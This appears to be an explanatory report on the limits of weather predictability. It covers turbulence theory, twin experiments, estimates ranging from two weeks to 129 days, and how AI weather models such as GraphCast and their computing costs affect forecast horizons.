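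Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025) challenge Lorenz's bound in a different way, using weather models that learn from past data. In *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, they call the bound "the predictability speed of light", but their experiments led them to doubt that small scales set the limit for the real atmosphere. The models strongly damp small-scale motion, though, so they are not well suited to testing its effects.

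### Measuring growth at every size of error

The finite-size Lyapunov exponent avoids the sum over scales. Take an error of size δ, measure how long it takes to grow by a modest factor r, such as 2, and average that time over many trials. Then

λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨t(δ)⟩,

where ⟨t(δ)⟩ is the average time. For extremely small errors this equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent.

In turbulence, an error of δ metres per second spoils the eddies whose own speed is about δ. Kolmogorov's relations give those eddies a turnover time of δ²/ε, so λ(δ) is roughly ε/δ². Halving an error makes it grow four times as fast. Adding up the growth from an initial error δ₀ to a tolerable error Δ gives a horizon

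T ∝ (Δ² − δ₀²)/ε,

in place of the logarithm. If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerable one, the forecast already lasts 99% as long as it ever could. All further improvement in measurement is worth the last 1%.

This formula gives the same result whichever eddies contain the error, so a very small percentage error in the strong large-scale winds can harm a forecast as much as knowing nothing about the weak small eddies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors dominated ensemble forecasts of two winter storms. They suggest that such errors, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts of regional weather. Where they do, better measurements can still improve the forecast.

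Boffetta and Musacchio (2017), in *Chaos and predictability of homogeneous-isotropic turbulence*, tested the theory on the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid. They simulated pairs of almost identical flows in a box with up to 1,024 grid points along each side, at Reynolds numbers from 434 to 8,224. The Reynolds number compares the stirring of a fluid with its viscosity, and a higher value means a wider range of eddy sizes.

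As the Reynolds number increased, the Lyapunov exponent rose sixfold, from 0.44 to 2.72 in the simulation's units, although the large eddies kept almost the same turnover time. The exponent, which measures how fast very small errors grow, increased as the 0.64 power of the Reynolds number, faster than the 0.5 power that theory predicts. But the growth rates of larger errors followed the same curve at different Reynolds numbers, proportional to the inverse square of the error's size, so stronger chaos in the small eddies did not make the large ones harder to forecast. The time for errors to reach eddies of a given size grew as the two-thirds power of that size.

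This is better evidence than the 1969 model because it comes from the full equations and doesn't depend on a choice about how to list the scales. But the atmosphere's Reynolds number is a billion or more, and a simulation at 8,224 can show errors spreading from small scales to larger ones over only a short range.

Real air and seawater often lie in layers, with lighter fluid above denser fluid, which hinders vertical motion. Powdel and Ray (2025), in *Uncertainty Growth in Stably Stratified Turbulence*, simulated this at five strengths of layering, including none, on grids of up to 512 points a side. They made a tiny local change to each flow and compared it with an unchanged copy. The stronger the layering, the lower the Lyapunov exponent, and errors spread much more slowly up and down than sideways. Their institute, the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, announced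 the result in July 2026 and described the gain as better predictability over short times (ICTS, 2026). The restriction to short times is appropriate, because the exponent measures how fast tiny errors grow, and in Boffetta and Musacchio's simulations it had little bearing on how long the large eddies stayed predictable. The Reynolds numbers in the layered simulations were also below those of the ocean, though Powdel and Ray expect the trend to persist.

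### Thermal noise as a floor

In a real fluid, viscosity prevents eddies below a certain size, about half a millimetre in the air near the ground. Errors at scales smaller than this grow exponentially, so the horizon formula applies to them and, in theory, better precision can again extend the forecast without limit. Mathematicians have proved this for two-dimensional viscous flow, which seems to contradict Lorenz. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two by noting that the proof helps a forecaster only if the model resolves the viscous scale. The grids of atmospheric models are at least ten million times too coarse for that.

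The precision required is also absurdly high. According to the formulas in Valadão and colleagues, at a Reynolds number of a billion the smallest eddies turn over about 30,000 times for each turnover of the largest. To extend a forecast by one turnover of the largest eddy, a forecaster would have to divide the initial error by roughly e^30,000, a number with more than 13,000 digits.

Long before that, the forecaster would run into thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules. This noise continues throughout the forecast, so a perfect measurement of the fluid at the start would not remove it. The forecaster would have to track the molecules themselves.

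Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether thermal noise alone could make large eddies unpredictable. The noise looks far too weak, since for air in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere its term in the equations is about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹ in units set by the largest eddies. The Reynolds number of this air is about 230 million, but direct simulations that include thermal noise reach only about 500, so the researchers used a shell model, which represents the motion at each scale with a single complex number and lets only neighbouring scales interact.

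They started many runs from exactly the same state and gave each run different noise. The runs separated at the smallest scales first, and the randomness then moved upwards, reaching eddies eight times as large whenever the elapsed time quadrupled. For eddies above about 10 centimetres, the time to become random was

t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3).

With their figures for air near the ground, this comes to about 2 seconds for a 10-centimetre eddy and 17 minutes for a 1-kilometre eddy. The formula does not include the strength of the noise. The spread of outcomes was the same with a different kind of noise and at higher Reynolds numbers. At the scale they examined most closely, the spread was at least ten thousand times larger than what thermal noise produces there directly.

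Bandak and colleagues interpret this as spontaneous stochasticity, which means that a flow's outcomes stay random, with definite probabilities, even in the limit where the viscosity and the noise both shrink to zero. This requires that the noise not shrink too fast, a condition that molecular noise meets. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, weaker noise always allows a longer forecast.

Two specks of dust show how randomness can survive without a source. Valadão and colleagues consider a turbulent flow with no viscosity, in which specks a distance r apart separate at a speed proportional to r^(1/3). In suitable units,

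dr/dt = r^(1/3).

If the specks start at the same point, the equation dr/dt = r^(1/3) allows the distance r between them to stay at zero for ever, but it also allows r to grow from zero as (2t/3)^(3/2). Determinism guarantees a single future only when the rules are reasonably smooth, and the slope of r^(1/3) is infinite at zero. Even the faintest noise separates the specks, and their distance soon stops depending on how faint the noise was.

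The Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can also have many solutions from one starting state. Eyink (2024), in *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory*, attributes Lorenz's limit to these multiple solutions and thinks Palmer and colleagues were wrong to look for its cause in the viscous equations. The same kind of unpredictability appears in simulations of two-dimensional flow, even though the viscous equations there have only one solution from each starting state.

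It is still unknown whether real fluids are spontaneously stochastic, since the evidence on thermal noise comes from a shell model. If they are, the flap of a butterfly's wings hardly matters. Valadão and colleagues added a tiny disturbance to their own shell model, at a scale where viscosity dominates, and averaged the results over a thousand runs. Viscosity first shrank the disturbance, in some cases by several powers of ten, before chaos made it grow. When the model included thermal noise, the shrinking stopped at the level of the noise, and the difference between runs then grew just as it would have without the disturbance.

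The probabilities of different outcomes can still be forecast, and Bandak and colleagues expect them to be the same whatever small disturbance sets off the randomness. They conclude that climate models will need random terms to stand in for the motions they leave out, even at the 1-kilometre grid spacing that model builders hope to reach within a decade.

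## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

Theories of turbulence suggest that there is a fixed limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, but they are a poor guide to how many days that is. Meteorologists have instead used models of the global atmosphere to estimate it. Their estimates range from about two weeks to more than four months, partly because they disagree about how the air behaves and about when a forecast has failed.

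### Where the two-week figure came from

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by a panel under Jule Charney, though most people credit Lorenz. The panel found that errors doubled every five days in an early general circulation model, a computer model of the whole atmosphere, and so put the limit at about two weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes the panel's caution that its estimate was "based on the most realistic of the general circulation models available".

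An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The panel's figure therefore fits a forecast whose initial error is about a seventh of the largest possible error. Halving that initial error would add five days by the horizon formula, and cutting it to a tenth would add almost 17. The 1966 estimate looks like a practical limit for the measurements of the time, since better measurements would extend it under the same formula.

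Three years later Lorenz's turbulence model gave a limit of 16.8 days for the largest scales. The model had no baroclinic processes, through which storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, so it supported the earlier estimate less than it seemed to. Vonich and Hakim note that Lorenz later accepted this criticism.

### Twin experiments

Most later estimates come from twin experiments. A meteorologist runs one model twice from nearly identical starting states, treating the first run as the real weather and the second as a forecast of it. Both runs follow the same rules, so the forecast has no model error, and the experimenter can make the initial error as small as they like. The time until the two runs no longer resemble each other is how far ahead a forecaster with a perfect model could predict, provided that errors grow in the model as they do in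 the real atmosphere.

Using two modern global models, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting the initial error to a tenth of its present size would lengthen forecasts of mid-latitude weather by at most five days, according to *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). That would extend them to about 15 days. In 2022, Tobias Selz and colleagues cut the error by up to 90% and estimated a limit of about 17 days. In his slides, Hakim (2025) puts this limit five days beyond the range of the present model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and quotes an estimate that forecasters could reach it in 40 to 50 years if they keep improving at the recent rate.

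Both studies estimate that forecasts could reach five days further ahead than they do now. Their limits of prediction differ by two days because one study has today's forecasts failing at about day 10 and the other at about day 12.

Judt's 2018 and 2020 experiments used models with grids fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly. Vonich and Hakim report that errors in experiments of this kind stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. The limit also depends on height. In a simulation by Garny (2025), the large-scale flow from roughly 50 to just over 100 kilometres up was predictable for 10 to 20 days.

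A gain of five days from a tenfold cut in error does not by itself prove that a fixed limit exists, because the horizon formula, which sets no limit, gives the same gain if errors double every 1.5 days. The evidence for a limit comes from much smaller errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with two physical models, the German weather model ICON and a simpler climate model called PlaSim. In both physical models, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each further cut in the initial error added less forecast time than the one before.

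Selz and Craig (2026) describe how this happens in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Tiny errors grow fastest where moist air rises and condenses, because condensation releases heat that drives the air up further. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in the two runs no longer match at all. The differences then spread outwards in gravity waves, which are ripples in the air driven by buoyancy, and the winds settle into a new balance between pressure and the Earth's rotation. From there the errors grow with the large weather systems until even planet-sized patterns differ.

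In real forecasts, errors skip most of this sequence because they start out large enough to disturb whole weather systems directly. Selz and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the butterfly effect becomes dominant only once initial errors fall to about 10% of their present size. Until then, errors grow mainly through ordinary sensitive dependence, and better measurements still lengthen forecasts at a reasonable rate.

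All of these estimates come from models. If simulated clouds amplify errors faster than real clouds do, the estimated limit is too short, and if a model smooths away small motions, it is too long. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the methods and experiments behind the 2019 estimate. Still, several groups using different models have produced estimates within a few days of one another, so a true mid-latitude limit of, say, 40 days is hard to believe unless the models share a serious fault.

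### An estimate from energy

Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth think the limit could be far longer. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* (2026) reports their estimate of 129 days, plus or minus seven. Toth objects that earlier studies had to assume how very small errors behave, because nobody can observe or model them. He and Zhang avoid this assumption by leaving error growth out of their calculation.

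Zhang and Toth start from the fact that a closed, deterministic atmosphere would keep all the information about its starting state forever. But the real atmosphere constantly absorbs sunlight, whose photons have random phases. They treat this randomness as noise that destroys information first at the smallest scales and then at larger ones. They argue that no prediction is possible once new energy has replaced all the old energy in the atmosphere. Satellites and other instruments measure the atmosphere's energy and radiation well enough to estimate how long this takes.

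The 129 days include a long stretch of poor forecasts. Zhang and Toth start with today's 14 days of skilful forecasts and add at most 57 days of equally good ones. They then add another 57 days in which skill would be just below that of today's forecasts. The figure to compare with today's 14 days therefore appears to be about 71 days.

Toth told Physics World that the central premise, that energy turnover time equals the limit of predictability, "came to us intuitively". This premise fails for simpler systems. No energy enters or leaves Heninger's frictionless pinball table, so its energy turnover time is infinite, yet a nudge of one atom's width ruins the forecast within twelve bounces. In a pendulum clock, the falling weight replaces the pendulum's energy many times a week, but the swing is still easy to predict.

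The premise also does not specify which energy to count. Nearly all the energy in the atmosphere is heat and the potential energy of air held up against gravity. By textbook values, the winds hold only about 1.5 million joules above each square metre of ground, and friction removes about 2 joules of that each second, which gives a turnover time of about nine days. Forecasters already predict large-scale winds further ahead than that, so the turnover time of wind energy is not a limit on prediction, and Zhang and Toth give no clear reason why the turnover time of total energy should be one.

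A longer forecast would also have to overcome error growth that meteorologists observe at large scales, where Toth's complaint about unobservable errors does not apply. Physics Today puts the doubling time of errors in low-pressure systems at about three days. Even if errors at smaller scales grew no faster, they would double 19 times in an extra 57 days, so the forecast would have to start with an error about 500,000 times smaller. The figure of 129 days may be harmless as a ceiling that nobody will ever reach, but there is little support for it as an estimate of where the limit lies.

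### Starting states chosen with hindsight

AI weather models pose a more serious challenge to the two-week figure. They are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict each weather map from the one before. They contain no equations of motion unless a designer adds some, and they run much faster than physical models.

Vonich and Hakim used Google's GraphCast, a model that takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts its state six hours after the second. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to any length. Google trained GraphCast on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physical model. The version Vonich and Hakim chose has a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 kilometres at the equator, and its training data ended in 2015.

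They took 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. For each, they ran GraphCast from ERA5's estimate of the weather and compared the forecast with ERA5's later estimates. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to any number in the starting state would affect the total error. They adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, reran the forecast and repeated this hundreds of times. To keep the search manageable, they fitted two days of weather first, then lengthened the period by three days at a time, up to 14.

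At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, which means the typical error in ordinary units fell by about 63%. The reduction in squared error ranged from 77% to 91%, and the method never failed.

For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the fit to 32 days. Forecasts from the resulting states had about the same error on day 15 as ordinary ones had on day 5. Vonich and Hakim judged usefulness by the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted departures from normal weather with the real ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. Forecasters commonly treat 0.6 as the lowest useful value. For the pressure pattern about five and a half kilometres up, the correlation stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5, and the forecasts remained measurably better than ordinary ones until day 33.

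Vonich and Hakim also checked whether the optimised forecasts scored well because they were blurred, since a blurred forecast can avoid large errors. The forecasts were mostly about as active as real weather. Tests on twelve cases with a different reconstruction of past weather showed similar gains.

Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state after seeing the weather it was supposed to predict, so none of these runs was a forecast in the usual sense. Someone who has watched a pinball strike a dozen pins could likewise search for a launch angle that makes a simulated ball strike the same ones. The search would show that such an angle exists, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the path of the next ball.

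A perfect model must have a starting state that leads to the right future, since the true state of the atmosphere is one. In 2026, Vonich and Hakim showed that an imperfect model with a coarse grid can also stay close to the real weather for about four weeks if it begins from the right starting state. They call this an existence proof and leave open whether anyone could find such states in real time.

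The optimisation could adjust more than ten million numbers, which make up two global maps on this grid. Vonich and Hakim point out that this is only about 1.6% of the numbers in the 32 days of weather they had to match, which makes the fit impressive. But successive weather maps are much alike, so there was less independent information to match than that percentage suggests.

Precision matters just as much to a forecaster. Fits longer than 14 days required such fine changes to the starting state that Vonich and Hakim had to switch from numbers with about seven significant digits to numbers with about sixteen. No weather instrument is accurate to anywhere near seven digits. In 2025 Vonich told the journal Science that they had found no limit and "ran out of memory first" (quoted in Slashdot's *30-day forecast?*). A forecaster, who has to measure the starting state, would be limited by measurement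 accuracy much sooner than by computer memory.

### Errors in the state and errors in the model

The new starting states might work because they are closer to the truth than ERA5 is, or because their errors happen to cancel GraphCast's own. Testing them in a second model can help separate these explanations, since a truer starting state should improve the forecasts of any good model.

Vonich and Hakim gave the optimised states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei. The reduction in its average error peaked at 21% on day four. In an earlier case study of the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved about as much as GraphCast's over ten days, and Vonich and Hakim concluded that model error mattered little. The larger sample does not support that conclusion.

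The average correction to the starting states also suggests a steady bias in GraphCast, in ERA5 or in both. Throughout the year, the 732 corrections shared a pattern that strengthened the circulation of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. If they had mainly repaired random measurement errors, they should have roughly cancelled out.

In a follow-up that November, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and made small changes to GraphCast itself, using a method that adjusts a large network through a few added parameters. This improved the forecasts about as much as changing the starting state had. When they allowed both kinds of change, very different combinations worked about equally well. We therefore can't tell from a good fit to later weather how much of the original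 error was in the starting state.

They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, keeping a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, the procedure could change only GraphCast. The gap between the two models' average error reductions shrank from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's forecasts, with the changes to both the starting state and the model, improved about as much as before. This suggests that much of the earlier correction to the starting states had been compensating for faults in GraphCast.

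The agreement partly results from the method, because Pangu-Weather was used to select the changes that later improved its forecasts. Both models were also trained on ERA5 and may share its biases. A model not used in the selection would provide a harder test. If the selected states passed it, they could help improve estimates of past weather, and perhaps reveal systematic errors in the estimates used to start new forecasts.

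### AI models without a butterfly effect

A long prediction horizon in GraphCast would be better evidence about the atmosphere if GraphCast amplified tiny errors as the atmosphere does. Selz and Craig tested whether six AI models do this: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that uses conventional equations to calculate the air's motion and a neural network to handle clouds and other small processes.

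Selz and Craig started each AI model from five nearly identical states for 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America. The differences between the states were one-thousandth the size of the usual uncertainty in a weather analysis. For comparison, they ran the physical model ICON with grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 kilometres. The finest grid simulated storm clouds directly, and the coarser ones matched the smoothness of the AI models. They looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, including rapid early growth of the differences and a forecast horizon that stops lengthening as the initial error shrinks.

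No AI model reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed none of the six signs, and their behaviour implied that reducing the initial errors further would always allow longer forecasts. Others showed rapid early error growth and an apparent limit to prediction, but both came from numerical noise. For some models, the result depended on whether the program ran on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip, which should hardly matter if the growth came from simulated storms.

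The experiment covered only one starting date, although the simulations were global and included many kinds of weather. The models' size and design made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspected that the training data caused the result.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four AI models built to produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. In 50 forecasts from each model for the same June day, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should, but lacked rapid early growth at small scales. This was clearest in the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM, whose forecasts at first differed far too little at scales of about 400 kilometres and did not catch up later. In the other three models, differences at that scale started near their maximum, so they could not grow rapidly.

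These results weaken the case that Vonich and Hakim's 27.5 days is a property of the atmosphere. They argue that they matched GraphCast to real weather, which included the effects of every disturbance from real clouds and eddies. If those disturbances scrambled the large-scale flow within two weeks, how could a smooth model follow it for four? It could probably do so because the optimiser was given the later weather and could adjust the starting state to reproduce the effects of later disturbances, which a forecaster cannot know about in advance.

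### Coarse-graining as a source of skill

AI models forecast real weather very well even though they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the accuracy and the missing effect to coarse-graining in the training data. The ERA5 data describe the atmosphere on a grid of about 30 kilometres, and most AI models learn to predict changes over 6 to 24 hours. Small eddies and individual clouds are too small or too brief to appear in these data.

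They tested the idea on a simple mathematical system that Lorenz proposed in 1996. Its eight slow variables represent large-scale weather, and its 256 fast variables represent small-scale motion and disturb the slow ones. The researchers trained networks of identical design on different selections from the same simulated data. The coarsest set contained only the slow variables at every tenth time step, and the complete set contained every variable at every step.

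The network with complete data behaved much more like the true system. Tiny errors grew explosively in it, and the smaller they were, the faster they grew. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network with the coarsest data, in which large-scale errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

More complete data can make a network's forecasts worse because the network never learns the rules perfectly, and if it simulates the fast variables, they amplify its errors. A coarse network learns only the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones. This leaves out some real influences but avoids creating a large error. Physical models have a similar trade-off, since finer grids reduce some errors but introduce small motions that grow quickly.

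Huawei's original Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own to test the effect of step length on forecasts of real weather. As the step shortened, tiny errors grew faster and their growth looked more like the butterfly effect. Useful forecasts shortened from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network.

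That fall may also have come from faults in the 1-hour network, which has to run 24 times to cover a day and so repeats any fault 24 times. The network also produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, which is a sign of unphysical behaviour. The simple system separates the two explanations better, because networks given only its slow variables kept broadly the same smooth behaviour even with the shortest time step. Frequent steps alone were therefore not enough to produce butterfly-like growth there.

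Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather. Friction and mixing erase differences, so reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly, and a physical model run in reverse soon breaks down. A network trained on ERA5 nevertheless produced useful reconstructions up to 6.5 days back, while its forecasts were useful up to 9.1 days ahead. In the simple system, this ability disappeared when the training data were complete. The weather in coarse-grained data is smoother than real weather, which makes it easier to predict in both directions.

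AI models can forecast the weather after learning from about 40 years of data. This is surprising because one older estimate held that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a method that searched for a past day almost identical to the present one. AI models learn general rules for how weather patterns change, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that coarse-graining makes those rules easier to learn.

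This account explains how a model can forecast well within the existing limits. Real clouds still disturb the weather even if coarse-graining stops a model from amplifying errors through simulated ones. A nine-day forecast from an AI model is no evidence against a limit of two or three weeks. However, because errors grow slowly in the model, the weather would look more predictable than it is, and an ensemble, meaning many forecasts from slightly different starting states, could understate the uncertainty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise this concern for forecasts several weeks ahead, where forecasters can offer little more than probabilities.

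### Different limits and different atmospheres

The estimates differ partly because researchers used different rules to produce them. Buizza and Leutbecher's 2015 estimate concerns ensembles. Averaging an ensemble cancels some random errors, and Vonich and Hakim report that this extends forecast skill to about 23 days.

| Estimate | Horizon | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Charney's panel, 1966 | about 14 days | Extrapolation from errors that double every five days |
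| Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | about 15 days | Mid-latitude skill with a tenth of today's initial error |
| Selz and colleagues, 2022 | about 17 days | The same kind of limit, with a different view of today's horizon |
| Twin experiments that simulate storm clouds | 17 days in the middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics | Time until errors stop growing |
| Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015 | about 23 days | Skill of an ensemble |
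| Vonich and Hakim, 2026 | 27.5 days | Useful skill from a starting state chosen with hindsight |
| Wei Zhang and Toth, 2026 | about 71 days, or 129 with weaker skill | Time for new energy to replace the old |

The figures of 17 and 23 days can both be right, because a set of forecasts may still improve on past statistics after any single forecast has become useless. Vonich and Hakim define the limit differently, as the lead time beyond which no adjustment to the starting state reduces the error. Twin experiments measure how soon nearly identical states separate, which is closer to a forecaster's problem, since the forecaster cannot tell those states apart. A chaotic system can have a long horizon by Vonich and Hakim's definition even if twin experiments give it a short one.

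Other disagreements are about the atmosphere itself. In physical models, moist convection amplifies tiny errors within hours, and the limit estimated from twin experiments depends on real convection doing much the same. Zhang and Toth reject this assumption as a basis for estimating the limit, and Hakim and colleagues doubted in 2025 that small scales set the limit for real weather. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one cloud moved, so the evidence has to come from forecasts. The twin experiments would be wrong if cutting initial errors to a tenth of their present size extended useful forecasts by much more than five days. Successful forecasts of daily weather three or four weeks ahead, made from starting states chosen using only the observations available at the time, would challenge them sooner.

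### Forecasts of averages

News reports about six-week forecasts usually refer to subseasonal forecasts, which cover roughly two weeks to two months ahead. These typically give the chance that a week or longer will be warmer or wetter than normal, and do not try to predict which day a particular storm will arrive. They can look further ahead because averaging over a week and a wide region cancels many daily errors, and because slow influences such as ocean temperatures shift the odds for longer than any storm lasts.

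*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) measures the horizon of such forecasts as the time until a bias-corrected ensemble no longer scores significantly better than probabilities taken from past weather. Using this kind of test, Buizza and Leutbecher found horizons of two to three weeks for upper-air conditions at a single moment, and closer to a month for averages over time and area. The exact horizon depends on how carefully the forecaster prepares the statistics of past weather, which are harder to beat when they properly account for season and place.

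Today's forecasts often fall well short of those horizons. In the same comparison, the American ensemble GEFS typically stopped outperforming historical statistics after one to two weeks for conditions near the ground. For some averages, including rainfall, it was often worse than historical statistics after one week. A forecast with no useful information should match those statistics, so doing worse is a correctable fault.

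In October 2026, Paul's *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* presented one advance as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. Better odds for the weather six weeks ahead would not challenge a two-week limit on predicting daily weather. Another method, from Microsoft Research, MIT and ECMWF, improves forecasts three to four weeks ahead by correcting the systematic errors of existing physical and AI models (Губайловский, *ИИ научил прогнозы погоды заглядывать на месяц вперед*). These errors recur, so a program can learn them from past forecasts without more accurate data on the present state of the atmosphere.

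## What more computing and better measurement each add to a forecast

Daily weather forecasts are now useful up to about 10 to 12 days ahead, several days short of the limits that twin experiments suggest. Forecasters try to close the gap with bigger computers, better measurements and better models. Each makes the others more useful, so it is hard to say how much any one adds.

In 1950, computing speed clearly limited weather forecasting. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, recounts how Jule Charney's team worked for 33 days and nights on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to make the first computer weather forecasts. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce, so it was ready only as the weather it predicted arrived. A faster machine would have made the forecast useful without any change to the observations or the equations.

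### The return on computing so far

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, examined how forecasts improved as computers became more powerful. They used records from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American weather agency, whose computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in forecasts of daily high and low temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

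They then fitted a straight line to the error against the logarithm of computing power. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the error fell by roughly a third of a degree Fahrenheit, whether the forecast was for three, five or seven days ahead. Accuracy therefore improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

A tenfold increase in computing lowered the error by about a third of a degree, which allowed forecasts about two-thirds of a day further ahead with the same error. For a computer of roughly the 2017 size, the fitted lines give an error of about 3.0°F three days ahead and 5.0°F seven days ahead, so each extra day adds about half a degree.

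Another set of figures gives a similar result. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about a day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *Diagnostics at ECMWF* (Rodwell and Jung, 2009) gives the same rate as ECMWF's official target. Computing power grew about tenfold every five years over the same period, so forecasts gained about half a day for each tenfold increase.

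Neither figure isolates the effect of computing. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 73% to 94% of the variation in accuracy, but satellites and models also improved steadily over those years, and anything that improves steadily will correlate with computing. The researchers reply that forecasters test the effect directly. Before buying a computer twice as fast, NOAA can run a calculation for two hours instead of the usual one and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they do not show that it accounts for the whole third of a degree, so half to two-thirds of a day is probably too high an estimate for computing alone.

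### Why each extra day costs so much

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the length, width and height of every box gives eight times as many boxes and, as Thompson and colleagues note, requires about eight times as much computation. The model usually also needs shorter time steps, because it becomes unstable if air or waves can cross more than about one box in one step. Halving the time step brings the total to about 16 times the original computation.

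ECMWF narrowed its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Many meteorologists want 1-kilometre boxes, which would represent mountains and large storm clouds much better. With 200 vertical levels and 100 variables, such a model would need about 2,000 times as much computing, and an ensemble forecast can multiply that by another 50 to 100.

Suppose that the error caused by the grid falls with the square of the box width, as it does in many standard numerical methods. If the work grows as the fourth power of the resolution, ten times as much computing allows boxes 1.8 times narrower, which cuts the error by a factor of 3.2. How much longer the forecast lasts then depends on how fast errors grow. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, put the doubling time of the fastest-growing errors in large-scale weather at roughly 1.5 to 2 days.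 At 1.5 days, the horizon formula gives

1.5 × log₂ 3.2 ≈ 2.5 days.

The next 2.5 days would need another tenfold increase, and so on. This is why accuracy follows the logarithm of computing power.

The historical gain was only about a quarter of this. Forecasting centres spent part of their new computing power on things other than finer grids, such as ensembles. A finer grid also doesn't remove other errors, including those in the measured starting state and in the rules for processes that nobody fully understands. As the grid error shrinks, these make up more of the total error.

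### Cheaper forecasts from AI

With AI models, a more accurate forecast no longer has to use more computing. In December 2025 NOAA began regularly using an AI model called AIGFS alongside GFS, its physical model. A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that GFS needs, and it is better at predicting many large-scale features and the tracks of tropical cyclones, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). If computing power grows tenfold every five years, that saving equals more than 12 years of growth.

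The ensemble version uses 9% of the computing of its physical counterpart and extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, according to NOAA figures reported by Unofficial Networks (2025). That is most of the gain that used to take a decade. In early tests, an ensemble that combined AI and physical forecasts did better than either kind alone, so the physical models still contribute something the AI models lack.

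Much of the saving in computation comes from coarse-graining. ECMWF's 2015 physical model advanced ten minutes at a time, so it needed 36 steps to cover the six hours that GraphCast covers in one. AI models can also leave out variables that nobody wants to forecast.

The published percentages leave out the computing used for training, as CBS News pointed out, although one trained model can produce any number of forecasts. They also leave out the computing used by the physical models that the AI models depend on. NOAA (2025) made AIGFS by training GraphCast further on estimates of the state of the atmosphere, called analyses, from its own physical system and ECMWF's. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) notes that physical models still supply most AI models with their starting states as well as their training data. If the physical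 models got worse, the AI forecasts would too.

More computing can also go into training. For *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of AI model under the same conditions, using more than 430,000 hours of processor time. The error in six-hour forecasts fell steadily as training went on. Aurora improved the most, with its average squared error falling by a factor of up to 3.2 when the number of training examples, counting repeats, rose tenfold. That means its typical error fell by a factor of up to about 1.8. For a fixed amount of computing, training a smaller model for longer generally worked better than training a larger one briefly.

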